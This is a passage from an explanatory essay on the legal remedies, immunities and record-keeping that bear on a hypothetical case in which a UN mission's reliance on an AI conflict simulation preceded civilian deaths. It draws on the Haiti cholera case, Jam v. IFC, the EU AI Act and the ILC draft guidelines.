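In 2020, thirteen independent UN human rights experts complained that the UN had paid no compensation and had offered development projects instead (UN News, *UN committed to a ‘brighter future’ for Haiti*, 2020). The UN's spokesperson replied that the international community had invested over $705 million in fighting cholera in Haiti, and that the country had gone nearly 15 months without a confirmed case. That was an achievement for public health, but it did not compensate people who lost a parent to cholera in 2010.

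### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

Not every international organisation has the UN's protection from lawsuits. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, lent money for a coal-fired power plant in India. People living nearby sued the IFC in the United States over damage to their land, air and water.

The IFC relied on a 1945 American law that gives international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but they can now be sued over commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States (Justia, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, 2019). The Supreme Court decided by 7 votes to 1 that the organisations' immunity had shrunk along with the governments'. Perkins and Pei (2019) write in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* that the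 decision reversed decades of precedent.

The ruling does not affect the UN, which the 1946 convention protects separately. It also helped the villagers less than the headlines suggested. Lower courts later found that their case was essentially about conduct in India, so the exception for commercial activity did not apply, and the lawsuit ended without a trial on the harm.

Suppose a development bank had used the simulation to decide that its contractor no longer needed guards for a road project near the town. American families of the bank's suppliers could perhaps sue over an unpaid invoice, but the families of those killed would have to show that their case was based on commercial activity in the United States. A field office's decision to send the guards home probably wouldn't qualify, even if someone had bought the software in Washington.

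### How far the two European AI laws reach

The EU's AI Act contains no general exemption for international organisations. Article 2(1) covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority and is located in the EU, as well as suppliers and users elsewhere if the output is used in the EU. Article 2(4) exempts an international organisation only when it uses AI while cooperating with the EU or its members on law enforcement or justice and adequately protects people's rights. A UN office in Vienna that used AI to simulate a political conflict could therefore fall under the Act, but its treaty immunities would prevent a regulator from searching the office or collecting a fine.

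The Act offers the market town little. The mission and the people who used the result are outside Europe. If the company is in the EU, the Act may bind it as a supplier, but most of the duties apply only to listed high-risk uses, which don't include conflict simulation. The military exemption in Article 2(3) may cover the tool anyway. Article 85 lets people complain to a national regulator, which can act against a supplier but can't award compensation. The revision proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 would delay the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, but would not change Article 2(4).

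The EU's own missions are more exposed, because the EU's courts can hear some claims against them. In a 2024 case about how the EU mission in Kosovo handled killings and disappearances, the Court of Justice held that EU judges may review a mission's acts unless they are directly related to political or strategic choices. A decision to withdraw protection might well be such a choice, but carelessness in preparing the note might not.

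The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds only those that ratify it. Under Articles 30 and 31, only states and the European Union can join, so the UN, NATO and the World Bank can't. Under Article 3, a party applies the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them, and Article 14 requires accessible remedies when AI leads to human rights violations. But Article 3 also excludes national defence and lets states exclude national security. So the government that supplied the platoon could be a party to the convention and still owe the families nothing under it.

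### Where the families could complain

The families would have several places to go, none of them designed for this kind of case.

| Route | What it could give them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The mission's claims board | Money, up to $50,000 per death | The UN may call the order a policy matter or an operational necessity |
| A complaint under the UN's 2024 Framework | A review of how the mission used the tool | Exists only if the organisation adopted it |
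| Internal investigation | Discipline for staff who broke rules | The families are at most witnesses |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | A finding that the Bank broke its own policies | The Bank did not finance the mission |
| Claim against the company | Damages | Proof of fault and of cause, without the UN's files |
| Claim against the state that supplied the troops | Damages in that state's courts | The UN gave the order |

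The claims board is the nearest thing to a court. Peacekeeping missions set up these boards to handle claims for injury and property damage, under limits that the General Assembly approved in 1998. Victims normally have six months to claim from the injury or from when they discovered it. The families would know about the deaths at once, but might not learn for years that a simulation had played a part.

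The UN's 2024 Framework provides for complaints about AI, but even an organisation that has adopted it cannot use it to waive immunity or pay compensation. The Framework would be most useful to someone inside the mission who wanted to object before the platoon left.

Internal investigators would have access to the files, which is a great advantage, but they would look for misconduct. The analyst who wrote "safe" may have been overworked and badly trained without breaking any rule.

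Since 1993, two or more people who believe that a project financed by the World Bank has harmed them, or may harm them, have been able to ask the Bank's Inspection Panel to investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. The panel's three members report to the Bank's executive directors, and management has to respond with a plan. The panel can't award compensation, and the Bank doesn't have to do everything the complainants want.

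A UN version of the panel would suit the market town case better than a lawsuit. A court has to estimate what the head of mission would have done without the simulation, while a panel would only have to establish whether the mission broke its rules by letting an untested simulation influence a deployment. Investigators with access to the files could probably establish that within weeks. The finding could also help the families in other proceedings, as the IFC's internal audit helped the villagers who cited it in their lawsuit.

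Suing the company avoids the UN's immunity, but the families have no contract with the company, and its contract with the UN probably includes a disclaimer that the output is no substitute for professional judgement. The company will also argue that a person made the decision. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. The directive covers only products put on the market after that date, and the law of the country where the deaths occurred may well apply instead.

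A government could also take up the families' case under Section 30 of the 1946 convention. When the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, the section provides for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which both sides must accept. Haiti's government never used this procedure for the cholera victims, and a government that arms the militia won't use it for the market town.

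### Immunity and remedies

Immunity has a good justification. A mission often works in a country whose government is fighting in the war. Without immunity, a judge appointed by that government could try the head of mission for moving a platoon, or order her to hand over the simulation along with the rebels' confidential positions. In *Third report on the settlement of disputes*, written for the International Law Commission, Reinisch (2025) gives two policy reasons for immunity. It lets international organisations function independently, and it protects them from individual states' influence through national courts.

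Host states sometimes change their position on immunity. In a lawsuit in New York, victims of Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 accused UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, of knowingly helping Hamas. The Biden administration had told the court that the agency was immune. In April 2025, the Justice Department took the opposite view, according to Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025). The judge still dismissed the case, holding that the agency was part of the UN, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* reports. An appeal was under way in January 2026. Supporters of immunity can argue that it worked as intended by keeping a UN agency's legal position from changing with an election, though the plaintiffs can object that no court has examined their very serious allegation.

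Liability might also make missions too cautious. An official who could be sued for moving a platoon, but not for leaving it in place, would tend to leave it, even when another town needed it more. Compensation can also be expensive. At $50,000 per death, it would total at most $1.55 million for the 31 deaths in the market town, but would have totalled up to $500 million for the roughly 10,000 deaths in Haiti.

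Still, these are all arguments against using national courts, and claimants could have a remedy elsewhere. The UN itself told the International Court of Justice in 1998 that UN immunity doesn't leave a claimant without a remedy, because section 29 provides another route. In the debates that Reinisch summarises, Malaysia accepted that immunity was crucial but said it must not obstruct access to justice. An independent claims body, with members appointed by neither the mission nor the host government, could read the confidential files without revealing their contents to a warring party.

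The International Law Commission moved in this direction on 29 May 2026, when it adopted draft guidelines on first reading, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Under draft guideline 9, states are to respect organisations' immunity. Under draft guideline 10, organisations are to try to settle their disputes with private parties and to provide appropriate ways of doing so. Fife (2026) explained in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* that guideline 10 is deliberately broader than section 29 because it isn't limited to private-law disputes. Under guideline 10, the UN could no longer turn the families away merely by calling the withdrawal a matter of policy.

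Fife also set out the draft's limits. Organisations would have to provide a procedure, but they would not have to reach a settlement or waive immunity. Under guideline 11, they should offer at least a "reasonable alternative" to a court. This could be an arbitrator or, in some cases, only an ombudsman, but it must be effective and must not amount to a denial of justice. The guidelines are recommendations and could still change before a second reading.

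None of this helps unless someone has set money aside. The experts on Haiti pointed out that asking states for a charitable contribution is different from asking them to meet a legal obligation. A mission that uses simulations in decisions about protection should therefore include a line for claims in its regular budget before anyone is hurt.

### The records a remedy needs

Whichever body hears the families will need to know who saw which output, when, and what they decided. A log for the invented case might look like this.

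| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February, 16:10 | Head of mission | Writes in a sealed note that the platoon should stay until April |
| 1 March, 09:00 | Analyst | Runs version 3.2 of the model 200 times, with attacks in 8 runs |
| 1 March, 15:30 | Analyst | Sends a note calling the district safe, without the 8 attacks |
| 2 March, 08:20 | Local office | Sends headquarters the women's group's warning |
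| 3 March, 11:45 | Head of mission | Opens the analyst's note but not the full results or the warning |
| 4 March, 10:00 | Head of mission | Orders the move, citing the simulation and the supplying government's request |

These six lines would change the case. The note of 27 February shows that she intended to keep the platoon in place, which makes it much more likely that the simulation changed her mind. The entry for 3 March shows that she never saw the warning or the eight attacks, so much of the fault lies in how the mission passed information to her. If the sealed note had instead recorded a plan to withdraw the platoon as soon as trucks were available, the simulation would have made no difference, and the families' complaint would concern the order itself.

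The supplying government's request is still a problem, because it reached her before the simulation did. She should have to give her reasons when she signs the order and say which would have been enough on its own. People can be wrong about their own motives, but an answer from 4 March is far better evidence than one she gives investigators after the killings.

The mission has an obvious motive to lose such a log, so the system should write each entry automatically and send a copy the same day to a custodian outside the mission. If someone dies in a district from which the mission has withdrawn protection, the whole file should be frozen, including the exact version of the model. The contract should require the company to keep its own copy and release it to the claims body. The UN should consent to that release in advance, so that nobody can later use the inviolability of UN archives to withhold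 the copy.

The families also need to know that a simulation was among the materials for the decision. A rule could require the mission to notify them of this within 60 days, in a language they read, and to give them the address of the claims body. The six months for making a claim should start on the day they receive the notice.
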